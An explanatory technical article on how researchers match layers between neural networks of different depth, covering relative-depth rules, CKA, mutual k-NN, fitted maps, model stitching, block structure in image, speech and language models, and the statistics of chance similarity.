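# Where matching layers between neural networks of different depth breaks down

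## What it means to match layers between models of different depth

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text as a sequence of small units (tokens) and predicts the next one. The text passes through a stack of layers, and the number of layers varies between models. Qwen2.5-7B has 28, and Mistral-Small has 40. Researchers who study the inside of such models often treat a layer in one model as the counterpart of a layer in another, usually choosing the one at the same fraction of total depth.

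Researchers want matching layers because much of what they learn about a model is tied to a layer number. A probe is a small classifier that detects some property, such as deception, from a model's internal activations at a chosen layer. A steering direction, a vector added to the activations to change the model's behaviour, is also applied at a chosen layer. Findings about where in a model a computation happens are themselves statements about layer numbers. To reuse any of these in a second model, someone has to pick a layer there. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) tries to carry probes from model to model. In its simplest transfer test, validation data from the source model determines the probe's depth, which may not suit the target.

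### Layers and the residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer layer has two parts: attention, which moves information between token positions, and a feed-forward network, which works on each position separately. Neither part overwrites what came before. At every token position the model keeps a running vector, the residual stream, and each part adds its output to it. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, write this out in two steps that combine to

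h(l+1) = h(l) + a(l) + m(l)

Here h(l) is the stream as it enters layer l, a(l) is the attention output, m(l) is the feed-forward output, and h(l+1) is the stream as it leaves the layer. The feed-forward network takes h(l) + a(l) as input. "The activations of layer l" will mean h(l+1).

The layer's own contribution is therefore the difference h(l+1) − h(l), and it is usually small compared with the stream. Csordás and colleagues measured the ratio of the contribution's length to the stream's length in Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. The ratio stayed fairly steady through the first half of the network, fell sharply around the middle, and rose again only in the last few layers. Part of the reason for the drop is that the stream gets longer as layers add their outputs, so a late layer has to write a longer vector than an early one to turn the stream by the same angle.

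Neighbouring layers hold similar vectors because each layer adds its output to the stream it receives. Suppose a layer adds a vector one tenth as long as the stream and at right angles to it. The cosine similarity between the stream before and after is then 1/√1.01, or about 0.995. So if layer 20 of one model resembles layer 12 of another, layers 19 and 21 very probably resemble it too, and the "best" match may be only slightly better than the others. For the same reason, a layer's activations come mostly from earlier layers.

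### Matching by position

Relative depth is a layer's index divided by the number of layers in its model. To find the depth-matched layer in a second model, multiply by that model's layer count and round. For layer 16 of Qwen2.5-7B and the 40 layers of Mistral-Small:

16/28 × 40 = 22.9, so layer 23

Gopal, Pravin and colleagues (2026) used this conversion to compare the two models in *Same Entity, Different Script*. The rule needs no data and no access to activations. It is a decent first guess because layers at similar relative depth usually match best when researchers measure them. It would be exactly right if every model went through the same stages of processing (one proposal has four) and each stage took up the same share of the layers in every model.

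Matching layers by relative depth from a 28-layer model to a 40-layer model leaves 12 of the 40 layers without a partner. For example, layer 15 maps to layer 21 and layer 16 maps to layer 23, so nothing maps to layer 22. In the other direction, from 40 layers to 28, some layers have to share a partner.

Another positional rule is "last-n" matching, which pairs the n layers of a small receiving model with the final n layers of a larger sender. *On the Opportunities and Challenges of Prefill-to-Autoregressive Cross-Model Transfer* (2026) compares it with relative depth. With supervised fine-tuning and a 1.7-billion-parameter receiver, last-n did better on two multiple-choice benchmarks and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. With reinforcement learning and a 235-billion-parameter sender, relative depth did better on GSM8K, scoring 89.35% against 86.5% for last-n. If the better rule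 changes with the training objective while the models stay the same, neither rule simply describes which layers correspond.

### Matching by similarity

The alternative is to run both models on the same texts, record the activations at every layer, and compute a similarity score for every pair of layers. These scores form an affinity matrix, with one row per layer of the first model and one column per layer of the second. The match for a layer of the first model is the layer of the second with the highest score in that row.

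The two models usually have vectors of different lengths, and even vectors of equal length have axes that mean nothing in common, so the score cannot compare coordinates directly. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares relations between inputs instead. Let X hold one layer's activations, with a row for each of n inputs and a column for each coordinate, and let Y hold the other layer's activations for the same inputs. Subtract each column's mean. Linear CKA is then

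CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of squared entries. An equivalent way to get the number is to build, for each layer, the n × n table of dot products between inputs, and take the cosine similarity between the two tables. Rotating the activations or rescaling them all by one factor leaves CKA unchanged. Stretching some directions more than others does not.

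Mutual k-NN, short for mutual k-nearest neighbours, is more forgiving. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) adopted it after CKA had shown only a very weak trend of alignment between models. For each input, find the k other inputs whose activations lie closest, once in each layer, and count how many the two lists share. In the notation of Wolfram and Schein (2025), in *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, with U(x, f) for the set of k nearest neighbours of input x in layer f, and D for the set of inputs:

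M(f, g) = 1/(k·|D|) × Σ |U(x, f) ∩ U(x, g)|, summed over every x in D

A made-up case with five texts and k = 2 shows the counting.

| Text | Two nearest in model A's layer | Two nearest in model B's layer | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | Q, R | Q, S | 1 |
| Q | P, R | P, S | 1 |
| R | P, Q | S, T | 0 |
| S | R, T | P, Q | 0 |
| T | R, S | R, S | 2 |

The lists share 4 neighbours out of a possible 10, so the score is 0.4. That sounds like partial agreement, but it is worse than chance. As Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, prove, two unrelated representations of n inputs score k/(n − 1) on average, which here is 2/4 = 0.5. Wolfram and Schein worked with 2,048 texts and k = 10, where chance is about 0.005 and even a score of 0.1 means something. For one of their texts, layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B and layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B agreed on 7 of the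 10 nearest neighbours, while layers 10 and 30 of the same Llama model agreed on none. (The two agreeing layers are not strictly depth-matched, by the way: with 32 and 42 layers in the two models, they sit at relative depths of 0.31 and 0.48.)

CKA also has a chance level, which grows with the width of the vectors relative to the number of inputs. For purely random vectors, the result of Gröger and colleagues implies a score of roughly d/(n + d) for n inputs and width d, so 2,000 texts and a width of 4,000 would give about two thirds even with no relationship. Real activations vary along far fewer directions, so the inflation should be milder, but a high CKA is weak evidence until someone has checked the baseline. Searching for the best-matching pair of layers raises the chance level further, because two models with 28 and 40 layers give 1,120 pairs, and the highest of 1,120 chance scores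 is above the average. Gröger and colleagues propose shuffling which text in one model is paired with which text in the other, then repeating the whole search to see how high the maximum gets by chance.

Picking the layer with the highest score can be tested on networks where the right match is known. Kornblith and colleagues trained ten copies of a ten-layer image classifier from different random starting points and checked how often a layer's best match in another copy was the layer in the same position. With linear CKA, it was 99.3% of the time. Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, repeated the test on two newer kinds of image classifier. CKA found the right layer 96% of the time on a convolutional network but only 35% of the time on small vision transformers, where no other method they tried did better. The test counts a miss by one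 layer as a failure, which may be too strict for transformers because their neighbouring layers are so alike. Still, the low score is relevant to language models, which are also transformers, and it occurred even though the networks being matched had identical depth and design.

### Matching by a fitted map

Instead of scoring similarity, one can try to predict one model's activations from the other's. Csordás and colleagues fitted a linear map for every pair of layers in Qwen 2.5 1.5B and Qwen 2.5 14B, and measured the relative error

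‖h₁₄ − f(h₁.₅)‖ / ‖h₁₄‖

where f is the fitted map and the subscripts give the model size in billions of parameters. The match is the pair with the lowest error. The method needs models with the same tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens, so that both have a vector at each position for the same piece of text. Their argument was that if the larger model did something new, its activations there ought to be hard to predict from the smaller one.

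The residual stream weakens that argument. Suppose again that a layer adds a vector one tenth as long as the stream. A map that reproduces everything the earlier layers wrote but misses all of this layer's contribution still has a relative error of only about 10%. A single layer could therefore do entirely new work and barely be noticeable in a matrix of good predictions. CKA and mutual k-NN have the same problem because they also compare the whole stream.

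Stitching tests a match by running the combined network. In *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021) freeze the first layers of one trained network and the last layers of another, then train only a simple linear layer between them. The stitching penalty is the loss of the combined network minus the loss of the network that supplied the last layers. If the penalty is near zero, those last layers work nearly as well with the other network's activations as with their own. The connecting layer has to be simple, or it could learn the task by itself. As a check, they stitched in an untrained network and got a high penalty, as expected.

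Stitching has advantages over a similarity score. Its penalty is in interpretable units, such as points of accuracy. Adding a thousand coordinates of random noise to a representation lowers its CKA with the original, but a stitch can discard those coordinates. Stitching is also directional, since layer A may work in place of layer B even when the reverse fails.

Stitching is bad at singling out one counterpart for a layer. Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, joined every ordered pair of 16 small image classifiers with ten to eighteen layers, at every combination of blocks. Each layer of the sending network stitched well into every layer of the receiving network at the same or a smaller relative depth, however far apart the two were, and not just into one partner as they had expected. Stitching can even fail to match a layer to itself. When Balogh and Jelasity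 stitched networks to themselves and trained the stitch on the classification task, only 64% of layers in the convolutional networks and 24% in the vision transformers were their own best match. Their explanation is that the stitch learns to produce activations that the receiving layers would never normally get but that happen to yield the right label. When they fitted the stitch to reproduce the receiving network's own activations, every layer matched itself. A working stitch therefore shows that the later layers can use the activations they receive, but not that the two layers hold the same information.

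### What a clean correspondence requires

Four conditions would have to hold for a layer number to carry over from one model to another without further checking. Each layer has one distinct counterpart. Matched layers come in the same order in both models. They also play the same causal role, so changing the activations at either has the same effect on what its model does next. Finally, no layer in either model is left unmatched.

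Models of different depth cannot meet all four conditions. Forty layers cannot be matched one-to-one with 28, as Wolfram and Schein point out for their own pairs. The open question is how the correspondence fails. If the deeper model does the same computation in smaller steps, its extra layers fall between matched ones, and a rule that allows several layers per counterpart loses little. If the extra layers do work that the shallower model never does, they have no counterpart, and a probe or steering direction from them has no matching layer to transfer to.

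| Method | One distinct counterpart | Order preserved | Same causal role | Nothing left unmatched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative depth | Assumed, up to rounding | Assumed | No test | No test; surplus layers follow from the layer counts |
| Affinity matrix | Testable: ties and shared best matches are visible | Testable | No test | Weak test, and only against a chance level |
| Linear map | Testable in the same way | Testable | No test | Weak test: small contributions barely change the error |
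| Stitching | Poor test: many distant layers can pass | Poor test | Partial test | Weak test: a stitch can succeed without a true match |

The causal column has the fewest entries, though it matters most for steering and for claims about where a computation happens. Even stitching covers only half of it, the forward direction. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) argues that two representations must also be compatible in the backward direction to count as functionally similar.

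A direct test is to intervene in both models. Gopal and colleagues did this for Qwen and Mistral-Small with activation patching. They replaced the activations at one layer and token position with those from a different run, and measured how far the model's preference between "yes" and "no" moved. If two layers correspond, the effect should appear at both. Even then, the result covers only the behaviour tested, since two layers could play the same role in matching names but different roles in arithmetic.

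## Image classifiers on CIFAR-10: many layers with nearly the same representation

Image classifiers are small enough that researchers can train the same design at many depths and from many random starting points, and compare how the layers match each time. Much of this work uses CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 colour photographs, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes such as cats and trucks. The networks are convolutional, which means their layers slide small filters across the image. "Layer" is used more loosely here than for transformers, where it means a block, because some similarity studies record activations after every operation and count each set as a layer. A network with a nominal depth of 164 can therefore contribute 500 or more layers to a comparison.

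### Repeating the layers of a plain network

Kornblith and colleagues built a ten-layer network in which each layer feeds only the next. They made deeper versions by repeating its layers two, four or eight times.

| Layers | Repetition | Mean accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1× | 93.9% |
| 18 | 2× | 94.8% |
| 34 | 4× | 93.7% |
| 66 | 8× | 91.3% |

Doubling the depth helped, but going further hurt, and the 66-layer network did worse than the ten-layer one it grew from.

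In CKA comparisons of networks of different depth, the deeper network's extra layers seemed to fall between the shallower network's layers. This mismatch is mild, and relative depth remains a reasonable rule for matching layers.

In the 66-layer network, unlike the shallower ones, more than half of the layers were very similar to the last layer. To check that this wasn't an artifact of CKA, Kornblith and colleagues trained a probe on each layer to predict the image's class. The probes' accuracy rose steadily with depth in the shallower networks but levelled off less than halfway through the 66-layer network, so the probes showed no improvement in classification from the later layers. If a shallow network's final layer matches the 66-layer network's final layer, it also matches thirty or so of that network's other layers about as well.

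They found nothing similar in a 62-layer ResNet. A ResNet, short for residual network, adds the input of each small group of layers to the group's output, much as a transformer does with its residual stream. But larger ResNets turned out to have a version of the problem too, so residual connections do not always prevent it.

### Block structure in larger ResNets

Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020), in *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, trained two series of ResNets on CIFAR-10. The deep series kept the standard width and had 32, 44, 56, 110 or 164 layers. The wide series had 14, 20, 26 or 38 layers and up to ten times the usual number of filters per layer. They trained each design from ten random seeds and computed an affinity matrix for each network, containing the CKA between every pair of its layers.

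In the small networks, this matrix looked like a checkerboard, because activations recorded just after a residual addition resemble each other more than they resemble activations from inside a group. As the networks got deeper or wider, a large square of very high scores appeared, mostly in the final two thirds of the network. The square showed that many consecutive layers had nearly identical representations, and Nguyen and colleagues named it the block structure. It also appeared in wide networks whose residual connections they had removed.

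Whether blocks appeared depended on the size of the network relative to its training data. Cutting the training set while keeping the design fixed produced blocks in narrower and shallower networks that had shown none with the full set. On CIFAR-100, which has similar photographs in 100 classes, blocks needed more depth to appear, so the experiments added networks of 218 and 224 layers. On CIFAR-10, extra depth improved accuracy very little, from 94.2% with 56 layers to 94.4% with 164.

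Nguyen and colleagues compared five seeds of a deep network and five of a wide one. Every run had a block, but its size and position varied between seeds. Runs of the same network shared their design and training data. They also had the same depth, so the relative-depth rule pairs each layer with the layer of the same number in the other run. Near the edge of a block, that can pair a layer inside the block with a layer outside it.

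Two runs of the standard-width 38-layer network, which had no block, matched layer for layer. Networks of different width and depth also matched at about the same relative depth if neither had a block. Layers inside a block did not resemble any layer in the other network, even when that network was a second run of the same design.

A layer of a shallow network can therefore lack a unique counterpart because several layers match it about equally well. CKA is a cosine, so a shallow layer that resembles one layer of the block must resemble the rest almost equally. Suppose two layers in the block score 0.999 with each other, an angle of 2.6°, and the shallow layer scores 0.80 with one of them, an angle of 36.9°. Its angle to the other is then between 34.3° and 39.4°, so its score is between 0.77 and 0.83. A different sample of images could easily change which of the two is the best match. The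 shallow layer may instead resemble nothing in the block, as Nguyen and colleagues saw when they compared networks. Every row of the affinity matrix still has a highest score, but in that case the highest score is also low.

### A few images with very large activations

It is odd that a pattern so uniform within one network should differ so much between two runs of the same design. The explanation starts from principal components. The first principal component of a layer is the direction along which its activations vary most across inputs, the second is the next most important direction at right angles to it, and so on. Linear CKA can be written as a sum over pairs of components:

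CKA = Σᵢⱼ λᵢ μⱼ ⟨uᵢ, vⱼ⟩² / (√Σλᵢ² · √Σμⱼ²)

Here uᵢ is the vector of the inputs' positions along the i-th component of one layer, scaled to length 1, and λᵢ is the variance that component explains. The other layer's equivalents are vⱼ and μⱼ. If one component explains nearly all the variance in both layers, CKA is approximately ⟨u₁, v₁⟩². Inside the blocks, the first component explained most of the variance and stayed nearly the same from layer to layer. When Nguyen and colleagues removed it from the activations, the block almost disappeared.

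Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022), in *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, then looked at which images produced this component. Most images had small values along it, but a few, which they called dominant datapoints, had values orders of magnitude above the median. These images also had unusually long activation vectors throughout the block. They looked alike, with blue backgrounds in one run of the 164-layer ResNet and white backgrounds in another. A solid blue image activated the first network's middle layers even more strongly than the photographs did, while a solid white one had much less effect, and the second network showed the reverse.

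A made-up example with five images and two layers of two coordinates each shows how one such input can dominate the score. Here, a is the length of image T's activation.

| Image | Layer A | Layer B |
|---|---|---|
| P | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Q | (1, 0) | (−1, 0) |
| R | (−1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| S | (−1, 0) | (−1, 0) |
| T | (0, a) | (0, a) |

Without T, the layers have nothing in common. Layer A groups P with Q, layer B groups P with R, and their CKA is exactly 0. With T included, and after subtracting the column means, the squared entries in the first column of each layer sum to 4 and those in the second to 0.8a². The formula then gives

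CKA = (0.8a²)² / (4² + (0.8a²)²)

| Length of T's activation | CKA |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.39 |
| 5 | 0.96 |
| 10 | 0.998 |

An activation five times as long as the others is enough to make two unrelated layers look nearly identical, because the similarity score depends on the fourth power of a, the activation's length relative to the others.

The same effect can make similar layers look unrelated. Suppose two networks agree perfectly on P, Q, R and S, but one has an activation of length 10 for image T and zero for a sixth image, U, while the other has the reverse. Their CKA over the six images is 0.04. Without T and U, it is 1. So when the blocks of two runs look completely different, part of the reason may be that each run has its own few dominant images.

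Mutual k-NN resists this because it counts every image equally. In the five-image table, none of P, Q, R and S has the same nearest neighbour in both layers, so with k = 1 the score cannot exceed 0.2, however large a is. Changing the kernel within CKA helps less. Nguyen and colleagues tried one version that ignores the length of activations and another based on distances. The blocks were weaker than with linear CKA but did not always disappear. They also used an unbiased estimator throughout, which corrects for the inflation caused by too few inputs but doesn't stop a few inputs from dominating.

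Dominant images are one example of a more general weakness in CKA. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey of similarity measures, reports that researchers have altered the activations of several layers to produce CKA scores chosen in advance, with almost no effect on the networks' behavior. CKA can also miss real differences. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) suggests that CKA fails to track errors on unfamiliar data because it is insensitive to moderate differences.

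### Redundant layers or a misleading score

To test this directly, Nguyen and colleagues left out the dominant images. For three runs of the 164-layer ResNet, they dropped the 10% of test images furthest along the first component and recomputed CKA on the rest. The block disappeared in all three runs. In one of them, dropping 1% of the images (about 100 out of 10,000) was enough.

That explains where the bright square comes from, but it doesn't show whether the layers are redundant, because the network is the same whichever images it is measured on. In the 2020 paper, Nguyen and colleagues tested the layers themselves in two ways. They trained a linear probe for the image class on every layer. The probes' accuracy rose throughout networks without a block, but hardly improved inside a block. They also deleted groups of layers one at a time, leaving the residual connections in place to carry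 the activations past the gap. Deletions in the middle third of the network had little effect on test accuracy in networks with a block, but a larger effect in networks without one. The drop in accuracy also seemed to depend on how large and distinct the block was.

A block in the CKA matrix is therefore a fairly good sign that the classifier can do without the layers in it, but weaker evidence that those layers do nothing. Units inside the block switched on and off about as often as units elsewhere, so each layer was still transforming its input nonlinearly. Without the dominant images, the layers in the block no longer had nearly identical representations. These layers probably keep changing the representation of most images, but in ways that add little to classification. If so, a probe for image class should work about equally well on any layer in the block, but a probe for some other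 property might not.

Changing how a network is trained can also remove the block. In the 2022 paper, Nguyen and colleagues added a penalty whenever a layer's first component explained more than 20% of the variance. The blocks disappeared and accuracy did not fall. It went from 94.4% to 94.5% for the 164-layer network on CIFAR-10, and from 74.0% to 75.2% for the 224-layer network on CIFAR-100. With the penalty, corresponding layers were also more similar between networks trained from different seeds. This is the best evidence that the dominant component disrupts the matching, although Nguyen and colleagues caution that any change to training can have other effects. Randomly altering the colours of the training images also weakened the blocks, as one would expect if background colour triggers them.

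Even a single network's representations may not match those from earlier in its training. In a 110-layer ResNet, the overall shape of the block had settled by about epoch 20 of 300, but the dominant images kept changing long afterwards. During the first half of training, the block's representations were quite different from those of the finished network.

### Two blocks in speech models

A Google Research blog post on the 2020 results, *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, listed as an open question whether blocks occur outside image classification. In *How Redundant Is the Transformer Stack in Speech Representation Models?*, Dorszewski, Jacobsen and colleagues (2025) found blocks in transformer speech models. They studied two families, wav2vec2 and wavLM, each in a 12-layer and a 24-layer version trained to recognise 35 spoken words. All four models had two blocks. The first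 covered roughly two thirds to three quarters of the layers, and the second typically covered the last four or five.

The blocks appeared under cosine similarity, CKA and mutual k-NN, and were more distinct under the last two. Mutual k-NN weights every recording equally, so a few recordings with huge activations can't fully explain the blocks.

Matching layers by relative depth can be correct on average and still pair layers from different blocks, depending on where the boundary between the blocks is. If the second block is four or five layers long in both model sizes, most of the larger model's extra layers are in the first block. Layer 9 of a 12-layer model would then be in the second block, while its depth-matched partner, layer 18 of 24, would be in the first. This example is only rough, because the published description of the blocks is approximate.

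Dorszewski and colleagues also deleted layers without retraining. When they started with the layers that changed the activations least, they could delete 25 to 42% of the layers and keep 95% of the original accuracy. When they deleted from one end instead, accuracy collapsed once an entire block was gone, though in the larger wavLM model it fell after only half of the first block. So layers could substitute only for others in the same block.

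Most models kept more than 95% of their accuracy when one or two small trained layers replaced the whole transformer stack. This is partly because telling 35 words apart doesn't need much of what the stack computes. Accuracy was still 79% with only a linear classifier in place of the stack. Harder tasks, such as transcribing a sentence, may well need the original layers.

### Signs of blocks in language models

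Several recent studies report blocks of similar layers in language models but interpret them differently. *Sliding-Window Merging for Compacting Patch-Redundant Layers in LLMs* (2025) computed CKA between the layers of LLaMA2-7B, Vicuna-7B and LLaMA3-8B and found a block in the middle of each model, while the first two layers and the last one differed from it. The paper interprets the block as a sign that its layers are redundant and the model could be compressed. *CAST* (2025) used CKA with a distance-based kernel and found three blocks, which it interprets as stages that extract features, compress them and specialise. If the layers of a block are redundant, any of them can serve as the counterpart of a layer in another network, but if the blocks are stages, one should match block to block and expect the boundaries to move.

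Some evidence suggests that these scores track what layers do. *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models* (2025) found that the more a layer resembled the others by CKA, the less the loss changed when the researchers substituted it. But some networks lack these blocks. *On the Importance of Hidden-State Refinement in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found that in LLaDA, a language model that fills in masked text over several passes instead of writing from left to right, linear CKA was highest between neighbouring layers and lower between distant ones, with a smooth progression through the network.

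Comparing weights instead of activations avoids the problem of dominant inputs. *DOCS* (2025) compared the matrices that determine what attention copies between tokens. It found two clusters of similar consecutive layers in Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 8B and Mixtral, and more than two in Llama 3.1 70B. The clearest cluster centred on about layer 19 of 42 in Gemma-2-9B (relative depth 0.45) and about layer 10 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B (0.31). The other cluster began at nearly the same relative depth in both models, around 0.65. Layers with similar weights need not produce similar activations, so this supports the activation results only indirectly.

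Language models have a close analogue of the dominant images. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) describes massive activations, in which a few tokens take extreme values in a few coordinates and then keep a nearly constant representation across layers. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that the extreme values appear abruptly at one layer, after which the first token's vector points in almost the same direction whatever the text is. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) identifies massive activations as the main reason that representations in the middle layers look compressed into a few directions.

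How much this distorts CKA should depend on what each row of the activation table represents. If every token is a row, each text contributes a first token with a huge activation in a shared direction, and those rows could produce a block as the blue photographs did. If each text contributes only its last token, the first token is not in the table. If each row is an average over a text's tokens and the texts have similar lengths, the massive activation adds nearly the same vector to every row, and subtracting the column means removes most of it. Two studies of the same model could therefore reach different conclusions about whether it has a block. Recomputing CKA without the extreme tokens, as Nguyen and colleagues did with their images, would show whether a block depends on those tokens.

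## Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B: eighty layers against thirty-two

Wolfram and Schein largely avoided the problem of massive activations because they recorded only the last token of each text and scored layers with mutual k-NN. They used 24 open-weight models (anyone can download their trained parameters) from Google, Meta, Mistral, Microsoft and TII, with 1 to 70 billion parameters and 16 to 80 layers. They ran 2,048 texts from OpenWebText, a collection of mostly news articles, through each model and computed an affinity matrix for every pair of models, using k = 10.

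That gives 276 matrices, and in all of them the high scores ran roughly along the diagonal, from the first layers of both models to the last. This pattern requires a text's nearest neighbours to change from layer to layer within a model, or the scores would be the same across the whole matrix. The neighbours must also change in much the same way in the other model, or no cell would stand out. Wolfram and Schein conclude that language models go through a largely shared sequence of geometries, which each model fits to its number of layers. The diagonal remained with k = 1. Some of the pairs are a base model and its fine-tuned version, where a match is expected, but 216 of the 276 join models from different developers.

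Matched layers can have quite superficial similarities. Layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B and layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B agreed on 7 of 10 neighbours for an announcement about ice-climbing training. Many of the shared neighbours ended with an invitation to follow someone on Twitter. Where layer 30 of the Llama model and layer 40 of the Gemma model agreed on 6 of 10, Wolfram and Schein could find no obvious feature that the texts had in common. A high score therefore shows that two layers group texts similarly, but not that both represent the property a probe is meant to detect.

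### Compression in the middle

Llama 3.1 70B has 80 layers and Mistral 7B has 32, so matching by relative depth pairs each Mistral layer with the Llama layer at 2.5 times its number. The match in the affinity matrix looked less even. According to Wolfram and Schein, the early layers appear to match almost one to one, while Llama's middle layers are highly compressed in Mistral. The late layers all resemble one another, which blurs the diagonal. They call this pattern typical and say that the first 15 to 20 layers of language models generally correspond one to one.

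The two descriptions differ greatly for this pair. Suppose the first 16 layers match one to one and Mistral's other 16 layers divide Llama's remaining 64, four each. The last column of the table gives the range that the significance test, described below, counts as near the diagonal.

| Mistral 7B layer | Llama 3.1 70B layer by relative depth | Llama 3.1 70B layer if the first 16 match one to one | Range counted as near the diagonal |
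|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 | 4 | 4–52 |
| 8 | 20 | 8 | 8–56 |
| 16 | 40 | 16 | 16–64 |
| 24 | 60 | 48 | 24–72 |
| 28 | 70 | 64 | 28–76 |
| 32 | 80 | 80 | 32–80 |

At Mistral's layer 16, the two rules give matches 24 layers apart. The one-to-one column is an idealisation and probably too extreme, because Wolfram and Schein also report that the best matches stay close to proportional depth in every pair of models. Both statements can easily be true for models with 32 and 42 layers, but they are harder to reconcile for models with 32 and 80. The real curve for this pair probably lies somewhere between the two columns. Wolfram and Schein do not quantify the compression they describe.

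They offer a possible reason for this but ran no experiment to test it. Models of every size have to parse their input, so the early layers leave little room for shortcuts. The middle layers might do more abstract and optional work, which a smaller model can fit into fewer layers.

An affinity matrix cannot show whether Llama does the same work as Mistral in smaller steps or does extra work that barely changes which texts are neighbours, because the compression would look much the same in both cases. Telling them apart requires other evidence, such as deleting the middle layers or predicting the larger model's activations from the smaller one's, as Csordás and colleagues did with linear maps between two Qwen models. They also found that the layers in the second half of Llama 3.1 70B make small contributions, which may be why its late layers are hard to separate.

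### How much the significance test shows

Wolfram and Schein tested the diagonal pattern statistically for every pair. A matrix that is not square has no ordinary diagonal, so they defined a generalized one. If the deeper model has n layers and the shallower one m, it contains every cell in which layer i of the deeper model and layer j of the shallower one satisfy

j ≤ i ≤ j + n − m

This region is wide. It contains exactly the pairs of layers that can occur in an order-preserving matching where each layer of the shallower model has a different partner. Each layer of the shallower model therefore has n − m + 1 permitted partners, or (n − m + 1)/n of the deeper model's layers.

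| Pair of models | Layers | Permitted partners per layer of the shallower model | Share of all cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B | 32 and 32 | 1 | 3% |
| Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B | 42 and 32 | 11 | 26% |
| Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B | 80 and 32 | 49 | 61% |
| Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.2 1B | 80 and 16 | 65 | 81% |

For Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B, the generalized diagonal is a band covering 1,568 of the 2,560 cells. The other 992 cells form two triangles in opposite corners, where early layers of one model are paired with late layers of the other. The test compares the average score in the band with that in the corners. It is strict when the models have equal depth and gets looser as the difference in depth grows, which is when the matching is in doubt.

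A simple t-test gave a p-value of at most 8 × 10⁻⁷ for any pair, but it treats the cells as independent, and neighbouring layers resemble each other. A block bootstrap allows for this. It cuts the matrix into overlapping blocks of 5 by 5 cells and builds 100,000 scrambled matrices from randomly drawn blocks. These keep the resemblance between neighbouring cells but lose the large-scale layout. The p-value is the share of scrambled matrices in which the band exceeds the corners by at least as much as it does in the real matrix. The largest p-value for any pair was 0.0048, or 0.0154 with blocks of 10 by 10. Since the null hypothesis is rejected for every pair separately, the claim that all of them have the pattern needs no correction for the number of pairs.

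The result is solid, but for models of very different depth it shows only a coarse correspondence. A made-up 80-by-32 matrix with no fine matching can also have a higher average score in the band than in the corners. Suppose every layer in the first half of one model scores 0.4 with every layer in the first half of the other, the second halves do the same, and all other cells score 0.1. The 0.4 scores then fill 1,040 of the 1,568 cells in the band and 240 of the 992 in the corners.

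| Region | Share of cells scoring 0.4 | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Generalized diagonal | 66% | 0.30 |
| Corners | 24% | 0.17 |

By a rough estimate, this gap is four times the variation expected between scrambled matrices, so the made-up matrix should pass the bootstrap test too. Two models that share only a division into early and late halves would then count as having diagonal structure. The evidence for any finer correspondence between Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B comes from the shape of the affinity matrix and the positions of the best matches.

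Layer matching can be tested more strictly between models of the same design. *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)* (2025) applies Kornblith and colleagues' test, which counts a match as correct only if it pairs a layer with the same layer in the other model, to five separately trained copies each of GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium. The test can't score matches between Llama 3.1 70B's 80 layers and Mistral 7B's 32, because the correct matches aren't known.

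### Chance similarity in wide and deep models

Large models can score high by chance because they are wide and because many layer pairs are searched. Gröger and colleagues work out the size of both effects.

For width, suppose two models' activations are unrelated, and every coordinate has mean 0 and variance 1 and is uncorrelated with the others. With n inputs and widths d₁ and d₂, the sample covariance between a coordinate of one model and a coordinate of the other will rarely be exactly zero. Its square averages 1/(n − 1). Squares cannot cancel, so over all pairs of coordinates they add up to

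d₁d₂ / (n − 1)

Linear CKA has this sum in its numerator. If both models have width d, the denominator grows only in proportion to d, so CKA's chance level rises with width. Gröger and colleagues prove that even when two representations are partly related, the measured CKA for a fixed number of inputs approaches 1 as the width increases, however weak the true relationship is.

Mutual k-NN has the same chance level at any width. For Wolfram and Schein, that level is 10/2047, or about 0.005.

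For depth, let μ be the average chance score, σ its spread, and M the number of layer pairs searched. Gröger and colleagues show that the expected best score is at most

μ + Cσ√(ln M)

where C is a constant that can be set to 3. The bound holds even though neighbouring layers give related scores.

| Layers compared | Pairs searched (M) | √(ln M) |
|---|---|---|
| 32 × 32 | 1,024 | 2.63 |
| 80 × 32 | 2,560 | 2.80 |
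| 80 × 80 | 6,400 | 2.96 |

Going from two 32-layer models to two 80-layer models multiplies the number of pairs by more than six, but raises this term by only 12%. How much that matters depends on σ. Assuming that each text's neighbours are an independent random draw, Wolfram and Schein derive a spread of about 0.0005 for their own scores. The best chance score over all 2,560 pairs of Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B layers should then average no more than

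0.005 + 3 × 0.0005 × 2.80 = 0.009

Real texts are not independent draws, so the true spread is probably wider. The spread would have to be nearly a hundred times wider for the search alone to produce a score of 0.4, which Wolfram and Schein use to illustrate how far their results are from chance.

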